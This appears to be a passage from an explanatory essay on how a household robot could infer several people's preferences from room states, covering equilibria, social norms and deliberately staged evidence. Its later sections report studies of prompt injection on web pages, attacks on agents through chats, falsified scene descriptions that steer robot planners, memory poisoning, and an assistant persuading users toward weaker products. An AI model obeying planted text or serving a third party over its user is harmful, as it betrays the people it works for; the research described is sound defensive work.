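*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) deals with a similar ambiguity in competitive games. Its method estimates both the players' rewards and how reliably they choose well, but it can recover the scale of both only if it is given the overall size of the rewards in advance. With the wrong size, it still recovers the relative importance of each feature. This would be less useful in the flat, because the robot needs the size of the rewards to compare how much Alice minds with how much Bob does.

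Suppose instead that Alice and Bob refuse to compromise. Each resets the thermostat to their own ideal whenever they walk past, and Alice walks past twice as often. The robot will find 22 degrees on about two-thirds of its visits and 16 on the rest. A single visit would mislead it, because it would see only the preference of whoever walked past last. After several visits, it could guess that two people are fighting over the dial, and it would know what each wants. Open conflict can therefore be better evidence of what people want than a settled compromise. A one-person model loses this information, because the single preferred temperature that best fits the readings is their average, which is 20 again.

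### A kitchen that nobody cleans

People can also leave a room in a state that they all dislike. Suppose four people share a kitchen. Each gains 3 if it is clean this evening, and whoever cleans it loses 5 by doing the work. Anyone who cleans it alone ends up 2 worse off, so nobody does. But together the four would gain 12 from a clean kitchen, much more than the 5 lost by cleaning it.

A robot that assumes the house has one occupant infers that a clean kitchen is worth less than 5 to that person, who would otherwise have cleaned it. This is true of each of the four occupants, but the robot treats it as true of the whole household. Suppose the robot could clean the kitchen itself, but the noise and delayed chores would be a loss of 6 to the household. It would leave the kitchen dirty, and the household would miss a net gain of 6.

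Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help much. A single Boltzmann-rational occupant with $\beta = 1$ who valued a clean kitchen at 12 would leave it dirty on only about one evening in 1,100, so the robot would nearly rule out the true total after seeing the dirty kitchen once. But four people with the same $\beta$, each deciding without regard to the others, would leave it dirty on 60% of evenings.

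The same four people could easily keep the kitchen clean by agreeing on a rota. Each would clean every fourth evening, which takes an average effort of 1.25 per evening and brings a benefit of 3. The robot would then infer that its imaginary occupant values cleanliness at more than 5, although nobody's preferences have changed. The state of this kitchen is better evidence of whether the flatmates have managed to agree than of how much they care about cleanliness.

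Knowing how many people live there would at least make the robot less certain. If it counts four toothbrushes and assumes that each person decides alone, it can infer only that a clean kitchen is worth less than 5 to each of them. The total value to all four could then be anything up to 20, a wide range that includes the right answer.

### What equilibrium adds

The dirty kitchen is an example of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Assuming that a group is in equilibrium lets an observer infer what its members want from what they do, as assuming rationality does for one person. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning uses this assumption to infer a separate reward function for each person from the way they act together. Inverse game theory works out which payoffs would make the observed choices an equilibrium.

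Modelling each person separately can improve estimates of what they want. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) used both multi-agent and single-agent methods to estimate one player's rewards in a simulated match. Overall, the multi-agent estimates were substantially closer to the true values.

But the same preferences can lead to several equilibria. Suppose the clean kitchen is worth 6 to each of the four people instead of 3. Cleaning is now worthwhile for anyone who expects the others not to do it. In four equilibria, one person always cleans and the other three never do. In another, each person cleans with a probability of about 6%, hoping that somebody else will, and the kitchen stays dirty on 78% of evenings. The upper limit of 20 therefore no longer holds, because a kitchen can stay dirty even when each of the four would rather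 clean it than leave it dirty. A kitchen can also be clean when only one of the four cares about it.

Zhang (2026), in *MA-UITD*, describes the difficulty as separating people's preferences from their expectations about others. For example, Bob may leave the dishes dirty because he doesn't mind them that way or because he expects Alice to wash them. Zhang's method infers each agent's reward function from recordings of all the agents acting together, without needing to know the dynamics in advance.

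Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little an observer can learn about players' payoffs from a single equilibrium. In their example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and the observer sees both of them hunt stag. This implies that neither hunter would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. It doesn't limit what they would get if both hunted hare, or what the first would get by hunting stag while the second hunted hare. The observer can fill in those payoffs so that stag is the first hunter's best choice whatever the second does, or so that the game has extra equilibria in which the two hunt different animals.

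This matters if the robot has to act after a change, such as a flatmate moving out. Reward functions that give the same account of what people are doing now can lead to completely different predictions about what would happen after the change.

Their remedy is to assume that people choose somewhat randomly, much as in the Boltzmann-rational model, which makes the equilibrium unique. The observer then sees people try every option occasionally and can learn from how often they do. This needs plenty of data. In their analysis of the basic problem, the upper bound on the number of samples grows with the number of possible joint actions, which rises from 5 for one person with five possible moves to 625 for four such people.

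Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, try to recover every assignment of payoffs that fits two players' behaviour instead of choosing one. Assigning zero to every outcome always fits, because players who don't care about any outcome have no reason to change what they are doing.

Even finding this set can be impossible if the observer assumes that the players are in an exact equilibrium. If Bob never cleans, cleaning must be no better for him than leaving the mess. But if he cleans once in a million evenings and never makes mistakes, the two options must be exactly equal for him, because otherwise he would always take the better one. No realistic amount of watching can distinguish "never" from "once in a million", although they imply very different sets of payoffs. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable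 if players choose each option they use with at least some minimum probability, or if the observer accepts behaviour that is only approximately an equilibrium. Under the minimum-probability condition, halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many observations.

Other recent methods get more definite answers by assuming more about the game. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can uniquely identify the rewards in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Flatmates don't fit this well, since they all benefit from a clean kitchen. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) estimates separate weights for each player when two players have two options each, and applies the method to simulated traffic. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) shows that the computation can be fast when the problem has a suitable form, so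 speed needn't be the main obstacle.

*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) uses changing circumstances. It takes each player's options and choices in a collection of situations, and looks for weights under which the players' choices in every situation form an approximate equilibrium. Holidays similarly revealed what Alice and Bob wanted from the thermostat.

All of these methods need to know what each person did, usually many times over. A robot that enters the kitchen sees only the result. To use equilibrium reasoning there, it would have to extend RLSP's sum to cover everything that everyone might have done:

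$$p(s_0 \mid \theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = \sum_{\substack{\text{joint pasts}\\ \text{ending in } s_0}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_t^i \mid s_t, \theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$$

Each person $i$ has their own weights $\theta_i$, but people anticipate one another, so each person's choices depend on everyone's weights. With four people, the 95 trillion action sequences from the earlier example become about $8 \times 10^{55}$. Dynamic programming would still avoid listing them, but the ambiguity would remain. A robot that sees only a clean kitchen can't tell which of the four people cleaned it.

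### Was it one person or two?

Before the robot can separate several people's wishes, it has to realise there were several people. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, tested how well people do this in the cookie-crumb experiments mentioned earlier. They showed participants small grids representing rooms, each with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners, and a pile of crumbs someone had dropped on the way from a door to a goal.

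The model assumes that people take efficient routes and are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on them. It then weighs all the routes that pass through the pile.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Fit between model and participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 40 | Infer the door and the goal in 23 rooms | Correlation 0.94 |
| 1b | 160 | The same, given the doors or goals of nine earlier visits, in 16 rooms | Correlation 0.91 |
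| 2 | 40 | Draw the route in the 23 rooms | Drawn routes about 17,000 times as probable as under random walking |
| 3 | 40 | Judge whether one or two people had been there, in 15 rooms | Correlation 0.76 |

In the first experiment, the researchers also compared the model with a statistical one that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal. Although they fitted this second model to participants' own answers, its correlation with those answers was only 0.49. In Experiment 2, participants drew more inefficient routes than the model did, but the doors and goals of their routes correlated at 0.89 with other people's judgments in Experiment 1a. This suggests that both groups were reconstructing what had happened.

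Experiment 3 is the most relevant to a shared flat. Each room had two piles of crumbs, and participants used a slider to show how sure they were that one or two people had been there. The model compares two explanations: one person took a route through both piles, or two people took separate routes and each left one pile. One person is a good explanation if both piles lie on an efficient route from a door to a goal, but if no sensible route connects them, there were probably two people.

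The model fitted less well here than in the earlier experiments. With only 15 rooms, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.91. The surface-feature model had a correlation of only 0.19, with an even wider interval, from −0.30 to 0.66. The largest mismatches came in rooms where one answer was probable but not certain according to the model. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that participants found it hard to compare the two explanations precisely.

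This task was much easier than the robot's would be. Participants knew that one or two people had been there and that each had walked straight to one goal, and nobody had scattered crumbs to fool them. Real traces also differ in how much they reveal about how many people left them. Thermostat readings of 22 and 16 on different days suggest more than one person, as do two piles of crumbs that no single route connects. But any number of people could have left a steady reading of 20 or a single pile.

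### Whose preferences end up in the room

A robot may learn mostly about the people with the most influence over a room, even if its model includes the right number of people. A landlord who forbids painting decides the colour of the walls. A retired person who is home all day will rearrange the living room more than a flatmate who works nights. The person with the most money chooses the sofa. RLSP has no term for influence, so it treats the results of all these choices as evidence of what the imaginary occupant wants.

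Some people have no influence on the state an AI observes. Suppose Carol moves in with Alice and Bob, who won't let her touch the thermostat. The temperature stays at 20 degrees whatever she wants, so it isn't evidence of her preferences. If the robot keeps the flat at 20 degrees, it will continue to ignore her preferences. The simpler rule of changing as little as possible would do the same, so that rule isn't neutral between the three of them either.

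Past occupants also have more influence than present ones over anything that is expensive to change. If a household replaces 10% of the fixed features of its house each year, chosen at random, then after five years it still lives with 59% of its predecessors' choices, which might include the height of the worktops and the position of the sockets. The household may have kept these features because replacing them wasn't worth the money, so keeping them is only weak evidence that it likes them.

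Codebases have the same problem. An agent that copies the most common style will usually be copying whoever wrote the most code, and that person may have left the company. The agent could learn this from the version history, but it still wouldn't know whose style to follow.

Even a robot that knew every wish and every source of influence in the flat would still have to choose a temperature. It could give everyone equal weight, give more weight to whoever minds most, or protect the person who would suffer most. These rules can lead to different temperatures, and the present setting isn't evidence for any of them.

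### Rules that everyone keeps

The robot may be able to avoid some of these conflicts by learning only what people have in common. The untested proposal by Shah and colleagues to separate tasks from conditions, described earlier, offers a way to do this. It would split each person's weights into a shared part and an individual part:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{\text{frame}} + \theta_{\text{task},i}$$

The individual part might be "go to the black door" for one person and "pick apples" for another. The shared part would include "don't break vases". The name comes from the frame problem in AI, which is that a description of an action has to specify everything that stays the same as well as what changes. The robot would then follow its own instructions together with the shared part:

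$$\theta_{\text{robot}} = \theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward it was given and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The robot wouldn't start picking apples when Alice had asked it to fetch her coat.

This approach works well for an intact vase. Suppose three people each pass it 20 times, with the same 10% and 1% chances of breaking it as before. It survives with a probability of 55% if all three are careful, 8% if one is indifferent, and 1.2% if two are. One careless person is usually enough to break a vase, so an intact vase suggests that all three were careful. A clean kitchen is much weaker evidence of what everyone wants, because one willing person is enough to clean it. The proposal should therefore work better for learning prohibitions than for learning which jobs people want done.

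A robot that put everything the flatmates had in common into $\theta_{\text{frame}}$ could still go wrong, because people can behave alike without sharing a rule. None of the four flatmates cleans the dirty kitchen, so the robot might conclude that the household objects to cleaning. It could also miss a condition that matters to only one person, such as keeping peanuts out of the kitchen because of Bob's allergy.

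People seem to distinguish shared rules from personal wishes when they watch each other. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) gives the example of a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray across the room to return it. That person might enjoy returning trays, but a local rule seems a more likely reason. Because a norm applies to everyone, the visitor can learn about it by watching several strangers without working out what each of them likes.

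Tan and Ong tested this with 200 participants in the United States. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on the table after a meal. Casey sees this and can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy, who can either ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing. Some participants estimated how likely each character was to want or do certain things, with and without a norm. The researchers used these estimates to set up several models, then compared the models' inferences about norms and desires with those that other participants drew from the characters' actions.

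The models differed in how a norm affects behaviour. The table shows how closely each model's conclusions correlated with participants' judgments.

| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms change both what people want and what they do | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms change what people do, but not what they want | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms change what people do only by changing what they want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
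| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The litter story supports the first model, and so do the participants' separate estimates. They thought a norm would affect what people want, and would also affect what people do even when their desires stayed the same. The tray story is inconclusive. In that story, the first model has the lowest correlation of the three complete models and does no better than the model without norms. Tan and Ong suggest that participants may have had different ideas of how norms work. Many were also certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone act, so the evidence could do little to make them more confident.

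In both stories, participants became less sure that there was a norm when someone broke it, and more sure again when the onlooker objected. These participants judged actions described to them, whereas a robot in the dirty kitchen sees only what people left behind, so it doesn't see anybody object. But it might find a note on the fridge from someone asking everyone to wash up. That would show that at least one person minds the mess, even though the mess by itself suggests that nobody does.

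## States arranged to mislead

Dirty dishes are a by-product of ordinary life, but people write notes on the fridge for others to read, and they also arrange objects to be noticed. They put out the good biscuits before guests arrive, or leave an umbrella by the door so someone will remember to take it. A robot that mistakes such an arrangement for a by-product can misjudge a household even if it is right about everything else.

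RLSP works back from a state to the wish behind it, but someone who stages a state starts from the conclusion that the robot should reach. If that conclusion is $c$, the stager chooses

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \big[\, p_{\text{robot}}(c \mid s) - \text{cost}(s) \,\big]$$

where $p_{\text{robot}}(c \mid s)$ is how strongly the robot would believe $c$ after seeing state $s$, and $\text{cost}(s)$ is the trouble of arranging it. Apart from the cost, the stager picks whatever the robot finds most convincing. RLSP can't represent such a person, because what a robot will think is not a feature of the room. So it explains a staged state as the work of someone who likes the room that way.

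### Who arranges things, and why

Deliberate arrangements don't all mislead, and some that mislead aren't hostile.

| Kind | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile staging | A coffee company leaves six packets of its coffee in Alice's cupboard so that her robot will reorder it | What the company wants to sell |
| Self-presentation | Alice drinks instant coffee but puts out expensive beans when colleagues visit | What she wants her colleagues to think |
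| Teaching | Alice puts one mug on an empty shelf to show the robot what belongs there | What she wants on the shelf |
| An AI system's own marks | The robot puts cushions on the window seat and finds them there the next morning | What the robot believed the day before |

Alice's expensive beans aren't meant to influence the robot, and they do show that she wants to have them out when her colleagues visit. A robot that puts them out the next time her colleagues come has understood her well, but it would be misreading her if it started buying them for her breakfast.

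A robot can learn more from a state that someone arranged to teach it. Suppose Alice owns a blue mug, a red mug and a blue plate, and the day before the robot starts work she puts the blue mug on an empty shelf. The robot starts out thinking three rules are equally likely: the shelf is for mugs, for blue things, or for blue mugs only. If Alice picked at random from the things that belong there, the robot should be 50% sure that the shelf is for blue mugs only. But if she was teaching, she would have used the red mug to show that the shelf was for any mug, or the plate to show that it was for any blue thing. Since she used the blue mug, the robot could then conclude that the shelf is for blue mugs only.

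A robot that distrusted every deliberate arrangement would therefore lose some of its best evidence. But a robot can also mistake an ordinary action for a lesson. If Alice merely put down the mug she was holding, a robot that assumes she was teaching becomes certain of a rule that has only a 50% chance of being right.

### What a 5% chance of staging does

Suppose the robot finds the six packets in the cupboard. Such a stock would be found in 40% of households that prefer this brand and in 2% of those that don't, perhaps because of a sale. The stock is therefore 20 times as likely if the household prefers the brand, so a robot that began with even odds becomes 95% sure that it does.

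Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the company is staging cupboards in Alice's street, and that it succeeds 90% of the time, whatever the household likes. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.9}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.425}{0.064} \approx 6.6$$

and the robot is only 87% sure. A 5% chance of staging sounds small, but the packets had only a 2% chance of turning up innocently in a household that doesn't prefer the brand. If Alice's is such a household, there is a 70% chance that the company put them there.

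More striking evidence helps surprisingly little. The most convincing evidence possible would be certain to appear if Alice preferred the brand and, without a stager, would never appear if she didn't. The ratio would still be only

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.9}{0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 22$$

If a stager is present with probability $q$ and succeeds with probability $m$, the ratio's limit is $1 + (1-q)/(qm)$. The table shows how the ratio approaches this limit.

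| Probability if they prefer it | Probability if they don't | Ratio with no stager | Ratio with a 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.002 | 200 | 9.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.0002 | 2,000 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 22 |

If the robot starts from even odds, a ratio of 22 to 1 leaves it with about a 4% chance of being wrong. That risk is acceptable for ordering coffee but not for throwing away a box of photographs.

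Extra evidence can even weaken the case that someone is a real enthusiast if the same stager could have supplied it. Suppose the robot also finds the brand's loyalty card on the fridge and its logo on a mug. Each appears independently with the same 40% and 2% chances as the packets, and a stager who succeeds leaves all three. The ratio is 6.6 with the packets alone, 4.3 with the card as well, and 2.4 with all three. A real enthusiast would show all three signs only 6.4% of the time, so a complete set looks more like the company's work. But if enthusiasts who stock the coffee always have the card and the mug too, the ratio rises to 9.4 with all three.

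In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that certainty can fall as the evidence seems to get stronger.

The example assumes that staging is equally likely whatever Alice prefers. A company has less reason to stage the cupboard of someone who already buys its coffee. If it stages only the cupboards of people who don't, the ratio falls slightly further, to 6.25.

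### Evidence that is harder to stage

The limit rises when staging is difficult. Suppose the robot finds a coffee grinder worn down by years of use, and a stager would manage to fake this wear only 10% of the time instead of 90%. With the other numbers unchanged, the ratio is 16 and the limit is about 190.

The evidence has to be harder to fake than to produce honestly. Someone who grinds coffee every morning wears out the grinder without trying, while a company would have to fake the wear. Six packets of coffee are a poor safeguard because they cost the company much less than it would earn from years of automatic orders. Written records can be even worse, because a program can produce a year of plausible shopping lists in seconds.

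A second source of evidence also helps if the stager can't fake it. Suppose the bank's records show regular purchases of the brand, with the same 40% and 2% chances as the packets. Suppose also that only a different stager, who is just as rare, could fake those records. The two ratios then multiply to 44, and the limit becomes about 490. But if there is also a 1% chance that somebody could arrange both the cupboard and the bank records, the combined ratio drops to 14. So the robot needs to consider who could have produced both pieces of evidence, as well as how many pieces it has.

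People present themselves differently when they have guests, so it matters when the robot observes them. Suppose the robot first sees the kitchen when Alice's colleagues are there, and 80% of hosts would stage the coffee for such a visit. The ratio of 20 to 1 then falls to 1.1 to 1. The same kitchen seen on an ordinary Tuesday is much better evidence of what Alice drinks.

People and machines can also conceal their aims. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) show in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how a radar can mask its strategy from an inverse learner by deliberately choosing slightly worse responses. Krishnamurthy (2025) reports in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that small sacrifices in performance can hide a great deal.

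### The stolen snack

So far the robot has treated staging as a fixed risk, but it could also try to work out what a particular stager would do. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people plan and interpret deceptive traces, using a task similar to the one in the cookie-crumb experiments. Two flatmates start in different rooms of a simulated flat. One walks to the fridge, takes a snack and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back.

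Their model has four roles, each of which builds on the one before.

1. A naive suspect takes a short route.
2. A naive detective assumes that the suspect is naive, and asks which flatmate's short routes pass through the crumbs.
3. A sophisticated suspect anticipates the naive detective, and accepts a longer route if it makes an accusation less likely.
4. A sophisticated detective assumes that the suspect is sophisticated, and works out which flatmate would have planned a route through the crumbs.

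The sophisticated suspect tries to minimise

$$C(p) = w \cdot \text{length}(p) + (1-w)\cdot \text{accusation}(p)$$

where $p$ is a route, $\text{accusation}(p)$ is the chance that a naive detective would blame the suspect for it, and $w$ sets how much the suspect cares about a short walk. The model assumes that the crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the way back.

In the first experiment, 100 participants drew routes for both flatmates in nine flats. Half drew routes for fetching a snack. The other half drew routes for helping to steal a third flatmate's snack, and knew that they would drop crumbs but not where. Stealing made the routes about 2.2 steps longer (95% interval 1.4 to 3.0), and the extra distance came on the way back, when the crumbs could fall. Participants often wandered around the kitchen to avoid dropping them somewhere incriminating. The model predicted the same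 pattern but a larger increase, of 4.5 steps. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, didn't produce longer routes when the task was to steal, although only 28% of its answers were valid routes.

The second experiment also had 100 participants in two equal groups. After practising as suspects, they saw 27 scenes with crumbs on the floor and used a slider from −50 to 50 to show which flatmate they thought had taken the snack. Those who knew that the thief was trying to avoid blame gave answers about 10 points closer to "uncertain".

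The table compares the detectives' average judgments with several models. The last two columns use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower values are better.

| Model of the detective | Correlation, naive | Correlation, sophisticated | AIC, naive | AIC, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates naive or sophisticated suspects | 0.97 | 0.93 | 206 | 203 |
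| Treats all routes as equally likely | 0.94 | 0.94 | 201 | 203 |
| Uses only distances between flatmates, fridge and crumbs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 207 | 185 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.83 | 232 | 213 |
| Uses the routes people drew in the first experiment | 0.78 | 0.56 | 239 | 241 |
| Uses the routes drawn by the other group | 0.56 | 0.76 | 248 | 245 |

The full model fits well, but a simpler one has a better AIC in both groups. For the sophisticated detectives, the model that uses only distances clearly does best. They may have blamed whichever flatmate seemed closer and then moved the slider towards the middle, without simulating a cunning thief. Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deception but may struggle to reason about it, and suggest that detectives might think harder if they were penalised for false accusations. The experiment compared the detectives' judgements with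 models rather than with a known culprit, so it can't show how often they would have been right.

It is sensible for a robot to become less certain when evidence may have been staged, as the coffee example shows. But staged evidence can reveal more in the flat than in the cupboard. The coffee company leaves the same packets whatever Alice likes. In the flat, only the thief has a reason to frame the other person, so if Alice took the snack, she would try to leave crumbs near Bob's door. A robot that expects this might therefore suspect Alice when it finds crumbs there. But a thief who anticipates that reasoning would go back to leaving crumbs near their own door, and so on without end. The robot's conclusion then depends on a guess about how many steps ahead the thief was thinking.

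### When the surroundings are made of text

Language-model agents work mostly with text that other people wrote, such as web pages, files and messages. Those that control robots often receive written descriptions of what the sensors detect. Anyone who can change some of this text can arrange part of what the agent observes.

A planted item can be a command, such as an unsigned note in the kitchen with instructions for the robot to throw out the vase. It can also be false evidence about the world, such as a "plastic" label on a crystal vase, or about what the user wants, such as the coffee in Alice's cupboard. An agent can resist commands by refusing to take orders from anything it reads while working. That rule doesn't protect it from false evidence, because the agent has to treat its surroundings as evidence to learn anything from them.

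Researchers have measured planted commands more thoroughly than other states arranged to mislead AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and co-authors, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive, which confirmed 12,075 commands aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400 commands. Website operators had placed 81% of the commands found in the archive. Many were defensive, with about 4,000 meant to protect content and 3,000 to identify AI visitors, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. About 70% of all the commands were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

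These commands rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

The average web page is a poor guide to a page that sells coffee, because stagers have most to gain where an agent's decision is worth money. If staging were as rare everywhere as these commands are on the web, a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would hardly change. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for known phrasings of commands, so they couldn't count false evidence.

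Commands written for a particular agent succeed more often. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran an agent on a real computer with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of 169 cases, depending on which of five models from early 2026 the agent used. Every attack through a group chat worked on all five models, because the agent trusted unverified participants.

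Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters text before the model reads it and checks each action before the agent takes it. With one of the models, GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1% of 899 ordinary actions. They designed it for this test and warn against treating it as general protection. Such a check might also let a shopping robot buy the coffee, since buying coffee is an ordinary action for it.

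An agent can know exactly what its user wants and still serve someone else's interests. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a provider controlled only the content attached to its own product. The provider knew nothing about the users, but the assistant, GPT-5, had legitimate access to their preferences and used them to argue for the product. Compared with neutral content, the provider's content raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. In a third of the tasks, the product was weaker than its rivals in both quality and cost. Real users may be harder to persuade than simulated ones. Better preference inference wouldn't have solved this problem, because the assistant already had true information about the users.

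### False descriptions and borrowed preferences

In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the user's instruction unchanged but falsified the description of the surroundings that a robot's planning model received. The description might, for example, give the wrong location for an object. The table shows averages over three simulated environments, counting only tasks that the agent had completed correctly with a true description.

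| Planning model | Plan adopted the attacker's aim | Robot carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97% | 48% |

The false description worked better than an open command in the same place. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the command affected 80% of plans and 35% of outcomes. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to practical obstacles, such as objects out of reach and plans with missing steps. A more capable robot might therefore carry out more of the false plans.

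They also tried this on a humanoid robot, which left its assigned route and walked towards a computer. The researchers had typed the description themselves because the robot's planner had no camera input. Their tests start from an already corrupted description and don't show how often an attacker could corrupt one. The researchers left defences to future work, but suggested recording where each part of the description came from, comparing input from different senses and rechecking the facts during execution.

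An agent that infers preferences from the room would be vulnerable to the same problem. RLSP gets the number of broken vases from the description of $s_0$. If the description lists two broken vases when none is broken, RLSP will correctly calculate what the described room, rather than the real one, implies about Alice's preferences.

*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the coffee example. On a social platform for AI agents, the tested agents read posts about other agents' experiences and stored useful preferences in memory. The posts truthfully described what somebody else preferred, but the memory systems recorded it as a preference of the agent's own user. Across five memory systems and six language models, this steered the agent to an attacker's tool in about 92% of cases on average. In a version meant to expose private information, the attack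 succeeded about 70% of the time.

A filter that looks for commands or lies would find little in those posts, since the preferences belonged to a real person in the scenario. Bu and colleagues recommend improving how memory systems track whose preference each one is. The robot in Alice's kitchen also needs to track whether Alice bought the coffee or a salesman left it behind, because a packet he left is evidence of his taste rather than hers.

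### Reading its own handiwork

A robot can make the same mistake about its own work. Suppose it is 60% sure that Alice likes cushions on the window seat and puts them there one evening. Every morning for a week, it finds them in place and each time counts this as 2-to-1 evidence that she likes them there. By the end of the week it is 99.5% sure, although Alice may not have noticed the cushions.

The robot should consider only what Alice did after it put the cushions there. If she would move unwanted cushions on 30% of days, a week without any change is 12 times as likely when she likes them as when she doesn't. If she would move them on only 2% of days, it is just 1.15 times as likely.

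RLSP avoids this problem because it uses the state of the room before the robot has acted there. A system that keeps learning doesn't have this protection, and neither does a new robot in a home where an older one used to work. Coding agents have the same problem, as with the ten copied functions. The version history helps only if it marks which changes came from an agent. If an agent saves its work under a developer's name, the next agent will attribute those choices to the developer.

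Accurate records don't fully solve the problem either. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested how agents turn past experiences into lasting memories, using 1,016 pairs of normal and manipulated cases. Fabricated records changed what the agents did later. Authentic records of successful actions could also mislead them if the manipulation changed the context around the records, which ones the agent kept, or the order in which it processed them. All six language models were susceptible, and the defences tested gave only partial protection.

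The robot with the cushions could fail in a similar way, although *MemForm* doesn't test what agents infer about people's preferences. If the robot keeps only the photographs from mornings when the cushions were in place, they will suggest that Alice never moves the cushions, even though every photograph is genuine. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that an agent may also come to treat risky behaviour as normal when its memories portray that behaviour as common or accepted. A robot that has left a pan on the stove unattended many times could then mistake its own habit for a household custom.

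## Telling the explanations apart and acting under doubt

In each example so far, the robot's model had one error. A robot in a real home doesn't know in advance which mistake it will make, so it has to weigh several possible causes.

### A saw without its guard

Alice asks her robot to get the workshop ready for the weekend. The safety guard is missing from her bench saw, and the robot can't see it anywhere. Alice may prefer to cut without it, or she may be halfway through a repair. The guard may have cracked and she may not have got round to replacing it. Bob, who shares the workshop, may have taken it off for a job of his own. Or a salesman may have hidden it so that the robot would order a new one.

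Then the robot finds the guard's screws in a tray. People often keep screws in a tray during a repair, but if the guard had broken off, the screws would probably still be in the saw. The table shows, with invented numbers, how this changes the robot's beliefs.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of screws in a tray | After | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice prefers it off | 30% | 0.2 | 18% | Put the screws away |
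| Unfinished repair | 25% | 0.8 | 60% | Leave the tray alone |
| Broken, never replaced | 20% | 0.05 | 3% | Order a new guard |
| Bob took it off | 20% | 0.2 | 12% | Find the guard and refit it |
| The salesman hid it | 5% | 0.5 | 7% | Find the guard and refit it |

The robot calculates the fourth column by multiplying the second column by the third and dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.335. A robot that considered only the first explanation would be certain that Alice dislikes guards, and might take them off her other tools.

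### When to ask

Suppose Alice loses 10 units of utility from any wrong response and 1 unit from a question, because it interrupts her. If the robot acts on its best guess and leaves the tray alone, it has a 40% chance of being wrong, so her expected loss is 4 units. The robot should ask, because she would lose only 1 unit from a question. More generally, if she loses $c$ from a wrong response and $q$ from a question, a question that settles the matter is worth asking whenever the robot's best response has less than a $1 - q/c$ chance of being right. In this example, that threshold is 90%.

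This conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented priors. The robot would have had to start out about 67% sure of a repair, instead of 25%, to reasonably act without asking.

The wording of the question matters more. If the robot asks whether Alice is in the middle of a repair, a "no" still leaves four explanations, and the expected loss only falls from 4 to 3.1, including the loss from asking. Asking "Why is the guard off?" could settle the matter with a loss of 1. That assumes Alice knows the answer, which she may not if Bob took the guard off without telling her. But the question is worth asking if the robot would choose correctly afterward more than 70% of the time.

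The robot could also wait. Suppose Alice would finish a repair within a week 80% of the time, and the guard would stay off under the other four explanations. If the guard is still off a week later, the probability of a repair falls to 23%. Alice's preference becomes the most probable explanation, at 34%, but the best response is now to refit the guard, because Bob and the salesman together account for 37%. So the robot shouldn't just act on the most probable explanation. Waiting has also left the robot less sure what to do, with an expected cost of 6.3.

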